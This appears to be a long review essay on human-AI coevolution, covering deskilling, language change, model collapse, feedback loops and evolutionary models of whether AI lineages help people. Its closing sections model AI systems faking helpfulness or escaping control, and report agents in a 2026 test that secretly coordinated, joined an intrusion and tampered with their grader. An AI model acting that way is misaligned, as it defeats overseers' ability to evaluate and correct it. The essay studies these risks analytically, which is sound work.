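A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after endoscopists stopped using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

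| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it, but almost none of the gain remained afterwards once the analysis accounted for which endoscopist had done each examination. The group's unadjusted detection rate stayed higher largely because the three with the lowest initial rates did far fewer examinations in that phase. For the experienced group, the plausible change in the odds of finding a polyp ranged from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31% is unlikely.

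The trials do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may pay less attention while they are used to having AI help, then recover after it is gone. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a decline in finding very small polyps, because it did not count them.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes another study that followed 53 endoscopists for three years. In examinations without AI, those who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. Doctors might have improved over three years anyway, so the study does not rule out some harm from AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs further testing, which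 seems right.

### When do people copy a habit from each other?

A habit learned from a machine becomes part of cultural evolution when people pass it on. To show cultural selection, researchers would need evidence that people copy the habit from one another and that it displaces alternatives. A rise in the habit's popularity is not enough, because millions of people could have learned it separately from the same chatbot.

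The podcast studies cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they do not record where each speaker learned a word. They also show little sign that AI-associated words are replacing their synonyms. Anderson and colleagues checked 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine", and found that 45 became rarer and 42 more common. But "delve" is so rare that it could sometimes replace "explore" without making "explore" noticeably less common.

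*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann et al., 2025) comes much closer to a test of cultural selection. In the experiment, 1,155 people earned points by choosing routes through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach large rewards later, and people rarely found it by themselves.

Brinkmann and colleagues arranged the players into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three players in the first generation were machines that had learned the game by trial and error. Players in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and recorded their own play for the next generation. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

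In 9 of the 15 populations that mixed people and machines, people kept using the machines' strategy in every later generation. In the other six, at least one person learned it, but it later disappeared. About 90% of the people who could learn directly from a machine chose to do so, and by the last generation, every player's line of teachers in the mixed populations led back to a machine. In the all-human populations, only one of the 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person.

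This meets Lewontin's conditions because the strategies varied, players with high scores attracted more learners, and learners came to play like their teachers. In a computer simulation of the same set-up, the choice of teacher was essential. When players learned from someone at random, adding machines no longer helped a hard-to-discover strategy become established.

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can last in a human population if people are unlikely to make it themselves, can learn it and can see that it works. Their experiment made it easy to see what worked by showing everyone's scores. Outside the laboratory, it is often much harder to tell whose habits are worth copying. People got no similar benefit from using the word "delve", and it became less common once they associated it with AI.

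The changes described so far can be sorted by how well they fit cultural evolution.

| Change | Best classification | Evidence of copying between people |
|---|---|---|
| AI-associated words in news and abstracts | Unclear, because chatbots may have written the text | None |
| Chatbots' words in unscripted speech | Individual learning, perhaps with some cultural evolution | No direct evidence |
| Biased judgement of faces and dots | Individual learning | Not tested |
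| Better decisions in Go | Individual learning, probably with some cultural evolution | Players can study each other's games, but those without AI did not clearly improve |
| Lower adenoma detection in Poland | Individual loss of skill, or a change in patients | None |
| The machines' strategy in the network game | Cultural evolution | Yes, over several generations |

### Are people becoming more alike?

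A few companies' chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people, so they could make people's language and ideas more uniform. Yakura and colleagues worry that this would reduce the variation on which cultural evolution depends. But the word counts are poor evidence that language is becoming more uniform, because when a rare word becomes more common, vocabulary at first becomes more varied. Variety falls only if the word crowds out others. To measure whether texts are growing more alike, researchers have to compare the texts with each other.

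*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves in Go have matched AI moves much more often since 2017. The research on openings found more innovation over much the same period. Both can be true because a move can be new compared with the past even if everybody now plays it. If 100 players who had used ten traditional openings all switched to the same new one, every game would look innovative, but the number of openings in use would fall from ten to one.

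Similarly, in the network game's mixed populations, no line of teaching that began with a person in the first generation survived to the last, when everyone's strategy descended from a machine's. This helped the players, because the machines' strategy was the best available. The same uniformity would have been dangerous if the machines had taught them a mistake, or if the rules had later changed and nobody remembered another way to play.

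### Could AI change human genes?

Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist, has considered how AI might affect human evolution through mating, fertility and selection on the brain. Dating apps already influence who meets whom, so they could change which people have children together. Some people might have fewer children if companion chatbots take the place of a partner. Selection on the brain might weaken if machines did more of people's remembering and planning. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and a smaller brain might then become less of a disadvantage.

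None of this would change the population's genes unless the people affected differed genetically from everyone else. For example, if chatbots reduced everyone's chance of having children equally, there would be fewer people, but no gene variant would become more common. But if chatbots appealed mainly to shy people and made them less likely to have children, and shyness is partly heritable, variants that contribute to shyness could become rarer.

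Animal breeders estimate the size of such a change with a simple formula:

$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$ is the average value of a trait among parents, weighted by their number of children, minus the average for their whole generation. $h^2$ is the trait's heritability, here the share of its variation that parents reliably pass on through their genes. $R$ is the expected change in the trait's average in the next generation.

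Suppose researchers measure sociability on a scale where people typically differ from the average by about 10 points. If chatbots led shy people to have fewer children, so that the average parent was half a point more sociable than the generation as a whole, $S$ would be 0.5. With a heritability of 0.4, the next generation would be 0.2 points more sociable. Changes in schooling or social habits could easily hide a difference that small.

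Any genetic change in response to AI would take decades to see. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, and the oldest children born since chatbots came into wide use are still far too young to have children of their own. Researchers could start by asking whether people who use companion chatbots have fewer children, but they would have to wait until those people had finished having children. It would then be hard to tell whether the chatbots had made any difference, because people who turn to a chatbot for company may have been less likely to have children anyway.

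### Human improvement as a design goal

Cultural change is fast enough for AI developers to influence now. In *Human Evolution Should be Treated as a Goal in Human-AI Co-Evolution*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should try to improve people as well as models, and value that improvement for its own sake, not only as a way to get better AI. The paper uses "human evolution" to mean people learning to use AI well, which is coevolution only in the loose sense.

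Their main reason is that people need different skills as they hand over more work. They describe four phases of AI use:

1. **Tool.** The AI answers questions and the person does the work, which takes critical thinking to judge the answers.
2. **Assistant.** The AI drafts pieces of the work, and the person needs enough expertise to check them and fit them together.
3. **Executor.** The AI carries out a whole task. The person has to supervise it, and to notice when their own understanding is falling behind.
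4. **Organization.** The AI coordinates many other agents. The person sets the rules in advance, which requires an understanding of how the whole system will behave.

People do less of the work in each phase, but the work that remains is arguably harder. It may also be harder to learn, because people have traditionally learned to judge work by doing it. A programmer who has never written much code may struggle to notice what is wrong with a program written by an AI.

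The research on skill gives this proposal some support. Go players used AI to study and became better players. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists used it to do their jobs, and they found more polyps only while they had it. Go and endoscopy are too different for this comparison to prove that the way people used AI made the difference, but it suggests that a system can improve people's work without improving their skills.

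Developers who adopted the goal of improving people would need a way to measure it. User satisfaction would be a poor measure because people rate flattering answers highly. Sánchez recommends testing doctors with and without AI, and the same approach could work for programmers or students. An AI system would count as improving people if they did better after using it, including on tasks they had to do without AI.

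## Do the changes in people and in AI cause each other?

AI has changed how some people speak and how some play Go, and developers keep changing AI to suit its users. Both can happen without strict coevolution, which requires a loop in which AI changes people, that change alters later AI, and the altered AI changes people again. Researchers have measured many of these steps separately, but rarely two steps of the same loop. The best-documented loop, between spammers and spam filters, involves very little AI.

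### Recommender systems

Most of the evidence that Pedreschi and colleagues collect on the loop between people and recommenders concerns the recommender's effect on people. Twitter, for example, gave some users a chronological timeline and others a personalised one. Personalisation gave political messages a much larger audience, and mainstream right-wing parties gained more than left-wing ones. The comparison measured how the recommender changed people's timelines, but not how their reactions then changed the recommender.

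Recommendations in online shops can widen each person's choices while narrowing the choices of the whole population, which *Social Physics* (2026) calls the diversity paradox. Suppose ten readers each buy a different book. If a recommender then leads each of them to buy two of the same three bestsellers, every reader has more variety, but the group buys three titles instead of ten.

A feedback loop can also form without any change in the people it concerns. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of policing in which software sends officers where it predicts the most crime, then updates its predictions using the crimes they record. If two districts have equal crime but the first recorded crime happens to be in district A, the software sends officers to A, where they record more crimes, so it sends them there again. The records increasingly overstate A's share of crime even though the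 residents' behavior hasn't changed.

Navigation apps change how people drive, and the apps respond within minutes. In 2017, several apps sent so many drivers off congested highways and through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. Drivers' choices change travel times, which change the apps' next suggestions. But an app can respond to traffic as a thermostat responds to temperature, without any change in its software.

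To follow the whole loop, researchers need to know what a recommender suggested, how people responded, and when the platform retrained it on those responses. Platforms own this information and rarely publish it. The available data usually include people's choices but not the suggestions before them, and don't show how often platforms retrain. Pedreschi and colleagues want researchers to measure outcomes at every retraining, for instance to see whether people's purchases become less varied each time.

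### AI-written text as training data

In a second possible loop, people publish AI-written text, and developers collect it from the web to train later models. The first step is well documented in academic writing. In science and engineering, the use of words associated with language models often grew by more than 3,000% after ChatGPT's release, according to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025). Increases this large are easier to reach for words that used to be rare.

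Some changes in writing have nothing to do with chatbots. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) shows that, in 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, most features of the writing were already changing slowly before chatbots existed. Average word length is an exception. It stayed between 5.0 and 5.4 characters from 1982 to 2020, then changed abruptly in the early 2020s.

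Most research on how AI text affects later models has been done in the laboratory. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each model is trained on the output of the one before. Rare things disappear from the models' output first, and eventually the output has very little variety. They call this process *model collapse*.

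A very simple model is enough to show the effect. Suppose it takes ten measurements and learns only their average and their variance, a measure of how spread out they are. It then generates ten new values for the next model to learn from, and so on. A sample is usually a little less spread out around its own average than the population it came from. With ten values, the variance of the sample is on average 9/10 of the true variance. If the variance starts at 1, its expected value after $t$ generations is therefore

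$$0.9^t$$

That is 0.35 after ten generations and 0.005 after fifty. With 100 values per generation, it is still 0.61 after fifty.

Statisticians can correct for the shortfall by dividing by nine instead of ten when they calculate the variance. Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with this correction, the variance eventually shrinks to zero in almost every run. The average variance over many runs stays at 1, but only because a few runs reach very high values.

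Words can disappear by chance when a model learns from a sample of text. If a word appears in 1% of sentences, a random sample of 100 sentences has a 37% chance of not containing it, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot pass the word on. Genetic drift follows the same mathematics. In the simplest case, the chance that one variant eventually replaces all the others equals its initial share, as it does for a gene variant with no effect on fitness. Model collapse can therefore happen without selection.

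Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model from Meta, fine-tuning each generation on text produced by the previous one. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. It started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original data. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the model got only slightly worse.

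Developers can also keep all their old data and add to it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories. The models got worse when the researchers replaced the previous data with each generation's output, but not when they added the output to the existing data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment were already AI text.

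They also proved a similar result for a simpler kind of model. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, generation $i$ adds at most $1/i^2$ as much, and the sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65.

Even a little fresh data can keep the variance from falling to zero. In the example with ten values, if one value in every generation is a new measurement from the original population, the expected variance levels off at about 0.64.

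No single percentage of human data prevents collapse in every model. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that errors kept building up in a model of the type used to generate images, even though 10% of its data was fresh in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models still got slowly worse when data accumulated, and stopped generating details such as glasses. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents it only under certain mathematical conditions. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that the settings used to generate text also matter, because making a model stick to its most likely words removes rare words from the next training set.

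Model collapse is a loop from AI to AI that would happen even if nobody read the AI-generated text. For people to be part of the loop, AI would have to change how they write, and their changed writing would have to alter later models. The experiment in which people picked up a chatbot's word for a mug or cup is good evidence for the first link. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) points out that today's language will become training data for later models. But researchers have not separated the effect of people's changed habits on later models from the effect of AI text published directly, which would be difficult without access to developers' training data.

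### Ratings and changing tastes

Companies also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether this could explain why chatbots overuse certain words. They had two versions of Meta's Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The first had only been pretrained, and the second had also been fine-tuned, partly on human preferences. The first used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the second used it 51.4 times.

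Juzek and Ward then asked 400 people to choose between pairs of abstracts with similar length and content. After the researchers excluded 187 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the remaining 213 chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

A small preference can have a large effect if training applies it many times. If each round of training multiplied the ratio of favoured to other texts by 52.4/47.6, or about 1.1, the ratio would grow roughly 80-fold in 46 rounds. Real training is less regular, and the two versions of Llama differed in other ways. The experiment makes ratings a plausible cause of the words' overuse, but does not measure how much they contributed.

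The next link would be a change in people's tastes in response to the models. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found a possible example in the abstracts of research papers. "Delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024, soon after researchers had publicly linked such words to ChatGPT. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which is too common to arouse suspicion, kept rising. Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were avoiding the publicised words. They reject GPT-4o as the cause because OpenAI did not release it until May. A smaller update to ChatGPT could have contributed, but that explanation would have to account for why some of the words ChatGPT favours declined and others did not.

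*Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) reports that newer models, which use "delve" much less, favour "via" and "beyond" when asked to title papers. Both words have become unusually common in real titles since 2025. This looks like a complete loop, in which ChatGPT spread a word, people turned against it, and later models dropped it and spread new ones.

Two of the links are uncertain. We don't know why the models dropped "delve". Raters may have turned against it, and *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* reports signs that people judge it differently from other overused words. But developers may also have removed it deliberately or changed their training data for some other reason. We also don't know whether authors have picked up "via" and "beyond" themselves or are letting newer models write their titles.

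Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, have come closest to testing a whole loop between people's beliefs and AI. They begin with a mathematical model in which many people and one AI try to estimate the same quantity. The AI learns from the people's beliefs and reports its conclusion back to them. They treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI, so everyone counts the same evidence more than once and becomes too confident. With $n$ users, the group settles on a false belief when

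$$n\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is how much the AI trusts each user and $\lambda_2$ is how much each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 means taking the other's belief as seriously as one's own. With 100 users, the group can go wrong even if both values are slightly above 0.1.

Qiu and colleagues then analysed 837,989 conversations from a website that let people use OpenAI's models. They measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, especially on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. But over the whole year, variety on these topics fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically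 significant.

Qiu and colleagues do not know why variety fell after the switches, and they call their evidence early-stage. Even if the new versions caused the falls, that would show only that changing a model changes what people write to it. A new version may differ in ability or tone as well as in the human data used to train it. To show a feedback loop, researchers would need evidence that the old version changed people's opinions and that those changed opinions then altered the new version.

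### Spam filters and AI-text detectors

In an arms race, each side changes because the other side has become more successful. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues) looked for one by running six versions of the SpamAssassin filter, released from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The filter checks messages against a list of known tricks, such as misspelling "Viagra".

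The new rules in each version of the filter became less effective against spam sent after its release, except in the newest version, which had only just come out. The 2007 version was the best of the six for over 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. One trick, an invalid Outlook message ID, fell from 23% of spam to 1% after the filter began to detect it, but another, illegal characters in the subject line, rose from 1% to 5% despite detection.

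There is evidence of influence in both directions. SpamAssassin's programmers seem to have added rules for a kind of spam once it exceeded about 10% of the total, and spammers then abandoned many of the tricks that the rules detected. But programmers tend to write rules for tricks that are popular at the time, and a trick at the height of its popularity is likely to decline anyway. For example, spammers' use of HTML code to disguise words began to fall at the end of 2003, months before SpamAssassin added rules against it in June 2004, though other filters may have caught it earlier. Comparing the targeted tricks with equally popular ones that no filter targeted would help to show how much the rules mattered.

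This loop is the closest of these to strict coevolution, because the tricks and the rules both vary, carry over from one year to the next, and spread or disappear partly according to how well they work. But people designed both, so the two populations are sets of human techniques that change by cultural evolution.

A similar race could develop between AI-text detectors and tools for disguising AI text, but the detectors may not yet be good enough to force anyone to adapt. Geng and Trotta had GPT-4o mini rewrite abstracts in full, yet their scores on Binoculars, a leading detector, barely changed. Human readers may put more pressure on writers than detectors do. Geng and Trotta cite research in which people who often used ChatGPT for writing recognised AI text accurately.

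Researchers could test for an arms race by repeating the spam study with old and new detectors and old and new disguised text. Biologists run similar tests on bacteria and viruses, thawing frozen samples to test each against the other's ancestors and descendants. If detectors and disguises were coevolving, new versions of each should do better against old versions of the other than against new ones.

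### Telling mutual influence from other causes

People and AI can change in similar ways because they influence each other, because only one influences the other, or because something else changes both. For example, if scientists take up a new subject, its technical terms will become more common in their papers and in the next model's vocabulary, even if no scientist uses a chatbot.

The best way to test whether AI changes people is to randomly assign which system each person uses, so that other influences should be about equal in each group. To test whether those changes in turn alter AI, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on data from people who had used an earlier version and one on data from people who had not. If the training was otherwise the same, a consistent difference between the copies would come from the change in people.

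Timing can rule out some explanations, since a cause has to come before its effect. A sudden change in people when a model is released is better evidence that the model caused it than a gradual change would be, because most other influences on people change slowly. But we can't tell from the release date alone which feature of the new model caused the change.

The experiment on judging faces covered part of a loop, in which people influenced a neural network and the network then influenced new people. The next step would be to retrain the network on the new people's answers and test whether the bias kept growing.

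The Avida experiment with digital hosts and parasites suggests how to test a complete loop. Researchers could randomly assign communities to one of three chatbots. Every month, they would retrain the first on its own users' ratings and the second on a different community's ratings, so that the second changed without responding to its own users. They would leave the third unchanged. If the first chatbot and its users changed in ways that the others did not, mutual influence would be the likely cause. They would need to assign whole communities because people in different groups influence each other, a problem that *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) notes in research on recommenders.

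### Does mutual prediction determine the relationship?

Two species that coevolve may become partners, competitors, or predator and prey. *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution* (Loewith, 2025) proposes that the outcome depends largely on how well each side can predict the other, which also affects the balance of power and the stability of the relationship. People have generally been better at predicting their animals, crops and tools than the other way round, but Loewith thinks AI may be the first exception. The paper plots relationships by human and AI predictive ability, each ranging from prediction by simple rules to hypothetical mind-reading.

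*Predicting the Machine* proposes that cooperation between people and AI may fail because people find it hard to predict artificial partners. Researchers can measure how well each predicts the other by asking people what an AI system will do, asking the system what the people will do, and scoring the answers. They should therefore be able to test whether better prediction makes cooperation last longer.

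An AI can exploit a person or help them with the same predictive accuracy, depending on the payoffs, so the idea that prediction determines the kind of relationship is harder to defend. Suppose an AI guesses which of two options a person will choose and is right 60% of the time. If the person pays it a dollar for each correct guess and receives a dollar for each wrong one, the AI gains an average of 20 cents a round at the person's expense. If instead each gains a dollar when the guess is right and loses a dollar when it is wrong, both gain an average of 20 cents a round.

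Power can also cause good prediction instead of resulting from it. A recommender predicts its users well partly because the company that owns it can record their choices, while users cannot inspect the recommender. An experiment could separate the effects of knowledge and power by varying how much each side knows about the other while holding the payoffs and the control over the system constant. Loewith's hypothesis implies that the relationship would change with what each side knew. If the relationship changed only when the researchers altered the payoffs or the control, the hypothesis would be wrong.

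## Under what conditions would selection favour AI that benefits people?

Selection would favour AI that benefits people if lineages that help people grow faster in the long run than lineages that don't. No one has measured a complete coevolutionary loop between people and AI, so the conditions come from mathematical models. Lo and Zhao, who built the most detailed one, doubted Butler's hope that machines would be kind just because they depend on people. In their model, people must also give their support mainly to the AI systems that help them, and must judge accurately which ones do.

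### Helping people as insurance

The individual in the model is an *instance*, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. A lineage, such as a model family, is all the instances that share an inherited way of behaving. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

In each generation, an instance takes either the *self-directed* action, spending all its earnings on making more instances, or the *aligned* action, spending a fraction $c$ of them on a service to people, such as public health work. The trait that a lineage passes on is the share of its instances that take the aligned action.

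In a normal generation, helping people only slows a lineage down. But with probability $p$, a shock hits all its instances at once, such as a failure of their shared weights or data centres. Instances that are not restored leave no successors. People restore an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, so $s$ measures how accurately they direct their help to aligned instances. A lineage may also be able to restore some of its instances without people.

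Suppose helping costs 10% of earnings, people aim perfectly, and the lineage cannot restore itself. The table follows lineages through 49 normal generations and one shock. Sizes are percentages of what the lineage would have reached if it had never helped anyone and lost nothing in the shock.

| Share of instances that help | Size before the shock | Share restored | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
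| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 61% | 10% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 37% | 20% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 8.1% | 50% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |

The lineage that never helps is ahead until the shock and then disappears, while the one that always helps loses nothing in the shock but is already far behind. Helping 20% of the time works best of these strategies, for the same reason that it makes sense to buy some insurance but not to spend all your income on it.

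Over many generations, the lineage with the highest average *logarithm* of growth comes to dominate. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a single generation with no successors ends a lineage, however much it grew before. Near-total losses also sharply lower the average logarithm. Investors use the same rule to maximise compound returns. Instances that never help have the most successors on average, because 98% of generations are normal, but that average does not determine which lineage dominates.

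The same logic explains the earlier result that a lineage grows fastest when its members choose each action as often as that action succeeds. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the environment rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. An instance that always does the task succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage made up only of such instances dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. In the fastest-growing lineage, 80% of instances do the task and 20% follow the rule, so on average an instance succeeds only 68% of the time.

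### How accurately do people have to aim?

Let $f$ be the share of instances that help, $a$ the lineage's own capacity to restore instances divided by people's capacity, and $r = 2s - 1$. $r$ is 1 when people aim perfectly and 0 when they help at random. If people offer no reward in normal generations, the best $f$ for the lineage is the one that maximises

$$p\log(1-s+a+rf) + (1-p)\log(1-cf)$$

The first logarithm is growth in a shock and the second is growth in a normal generation, leaving out constants. Setting the slope to zero gives Lo and Zhao's result:

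$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{1-s}{r} - (1-p)\frac{a}{r}$$

A result below 0 means that no instances help, and a result above 1 means that all do. The first term is the value of help as insurance, which rises with the risk of a shock and falls with the burden of helping. The second term reflects the self-directed instances that people restore by mistake, which get the protection without helping. The third reflects the lineage's ability to manage without people.

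With a 2% chance of a shock and a 10% cost of helping, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy of people's aim, $s$ | Lineage's own capacity, $a$ | Share that helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 7.75% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | above 0.063 | 0% |
| below 0.855 | 0 | 0% |

Help can disappear long before AI becomes independent of people. When people's aim is 90% accurate, a lineage stops helping once it can restore about 6% as much as people can. Even with perfect aim, it stops at about 20%.

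If people restore AI systems at random, selection in the model favours AI that gives people no help at all, however much AI depends on them, because rival lineages then benefit just as much without giving anything up.

Rewards in normal generations change the picture considerably. Suppose people also give extra resources to instances they judge to be aligned, worth a fraction $B$ of normal earnings. Selection then favours helping all the time if

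$$rB \geq c$$

because the extra reward that an aligned instance can expect covers its cost. At 90% accuracy and a 10% cost, this takes a reward of 12.5%. A reward of only 5% already raises the share that helps from 7.75% to about 21%. Companies and customers do pay for useful AI, so the figures without rewards are better read as a lower limit than as a description of today's market.

### How the incentive can disappear

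A lineage could put resources into its own backup systems instead of into helping people. In the model, resources put into help yield extra restoration from people at a rate of $r/c$ times human capacity, which is 8 in the example with 90% accuracy. If backup systems yield more restoration for the same resources, selection favours a complete switch to them. Help could therefore stop suddenly, with little warning, as the technology improves.

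Help can also decline without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance gets less restoration as the AI population grows. For the lineage in the table whose own capacity is 5% of people's, a 27% increase in the AI population would push that ratio past 6.3%, and selection would no longer favour any help.

People may also stop directing their help to the AI systems that benefit them. Finding out which systems are helpful takes effort, and the benefits go to everyone, including those who don't make that effort. Suppose some people identify helpful systems perfectly and the rest help systems at random. For overall accuracy to exceed 0.855, at least 71% of people have to be careful, or 89% if the careful ones are right only 90% of the time. Below that level, AI does not help anyone, so careful people get nothing for their effort.

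Lo and Zhao find that if everyone shares the benefits equally, careful people always lose out to careless ones. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, they can spread, but only if they start as a large enough share of the population. The model treats carefulness as a heritable trait that affects how many descendants people leave, so its effects would take generations to matter. Free riding could spread much faster if companies and customers copy one another. But societies often solve this kind of problem by paying inspectors, as they do for food safety, and the model leaves out such institutions.

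Users persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o because they liked it, and people often like flattery. So even if everyone made the effort to support the models they prefer, that support might not go to the models that benefit people.

### Some help may not be enough

Selection could favour some help and still leave people worse off. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises the growth rate of the human population, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to that increase, the human population keeps growing only if the share of aligned activity exceeds

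$$\frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

where $\beta_+$ is the benefit from a unit of aligned activity and $\beta_-$ is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity. If the two are equal, AI has to help more than half the time. At the 20% in the best case above, a unit of help would have to do more than four times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm. At 7.75%, it would have to do about twelve times as much.

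Below this threshold, the outcome depends on whether AI can recover from shocks without people. If it can't, the shrinking human population restores fewer AI instances, the AI population collapses after the next few shocks, and the human population recovers. If AI can recover and grow quickly by itself, the human decline reinforces itself, because fewer people restore fewer instances, AI gains less from helping them, and their numbers fall further.

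The same feedback can also benefit people, and whether it does may depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only when shocks occurred. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. Of the two runs they show in detail, people did well in the one with five early shocks and died out in the one with only one. Shocks slowed the growth of AI, which gave people time to become numerous enough for their support to matter.

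### What happens when controls end

For now, people can refuse to copy AI systems that don't help them. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that removes some successors of any system evaluators judge to be self-directed. A system can respond by helping, carrying on as before, faking helpfulness, or escaping to computers that people don't control.

Suppose that helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking by 15% and escaping by 20%, and that evaluators misjudge one in ten of the systems that aren't faking. Selection then favours systems that really help only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a penalised system's successors. If the penalty is weaker, systems that carry on as before grow fastest. Fakers grow fastest if it is stronger, because evaluators never catch them but still punish some helpful systems by mistake.

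The upper limit on the penalty therefore comes from evaluators punishing helpful systems by mistake. Without these mistakes, even the strongest penalty would favour real help in this example. The assumption that faking always works is also extreme. An evaluator who caught some fakers could safely use stronger penalties.

There is already evidence of AI agents putting effort into fooling evaluators. Brennan and colleagues describe a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, each meant to work separately on a cybersecurity task, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, deceiving or tampering with the system that graded them. The case shows that agents can put effort into fooling evaluators, but not that selection produced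 this behaviour.

Suppose controls have worked and AI really is helpful. Once the controls end, selection follows whatever incentives remain. If people then support AI at random, and a fully helpful lineage is 5% less fit than a self-directed one, the ratio of the helpful lineage's size to the other's falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations, or one human generation.

The decline can be much slower if people still aim fairly well. In three sets of simulations with 50 AI generations per human generation, the average share of helpful instances stayed at or above 87% during the first human generation after controls ended, although it would eventually settle at between 20% and 48%. The typical population took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to its final level. Someone who checked soon after controls ended could easily conclude that the controls were no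 longer needed.

An agent can lose good conduct through training as well as through selection. Brennan and colleagues study an agent that counts how often its environment has rewarded each action and chooses actions in proportion to those counts. If people have rewarded good conduct 80 times and task completion 20 times, the agent puts the task first about 20% of the time. Another 60 rounds of training that reward only the task raise that share to 50%. If the initial counts were 800 and 200, reaching 50% would take 600 rounds. Longer experience with people therefore makes good conduct harder to undo, unless the agent forgets its early experience. Such training can't undo a built-in prohibition, but it also can't correct the prohibition if it turns out to be mistaken.

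### How much weight can the numbers bear?

The model's most doubtful assumption for AI is that the instances of a lineage act independently. A lineage's risk is lower when some instances help and others don't, but copies of the same model tend to act alike in the same situation. Lo and Zhao show that if all instances act alike in each generation, selection favours either always helping or never helping. With a 2% risk of shocks and a 10% cost, it favours always helping only if people's aim is more than 99.4% accurate. In the main model, the threshold for selection to favour any help is 85.5%.

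This problem would be smaller if each instance divided its effort between helping and growing, and people restored it in proportion to the help it gave. The arithmetic would then be the same as in the main model, even if all instances were identical.

The assumption that helping has a fixed cost also fits AI companies poorly. Many useful services earn money, so helping may have no net cost. Other kinds of good behaviour, such as refusing a profitable but harmful request, may lose a company a lot of money. Some actions are both helpful and self-directed, as when a chatbot gives good medical advice but also encourages dependence.

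The model simplifies the human side even more, linking AI behaviour directly to human population growth and leaving out jobs, prices, governments and health care. If AI made people poorer or less free without reducing their numbers, the model would not count that as harm.

Selection in the model can also be very slow. In the example with perfect aim, a lineage that helps 20% of the time grows only about 0.4% faster per generation than one that helps 10% of the time. If the more helpful lineage starts a hundredth as common, it needs almost 1,200 generations on average to catch up. Even with a new generation every three months, that would take about 300 years, and engineers would have redesigned every lineage many times by then. The model is more useful for showing which behaviour the incentives favour than for predicting when that behaviour will become common.

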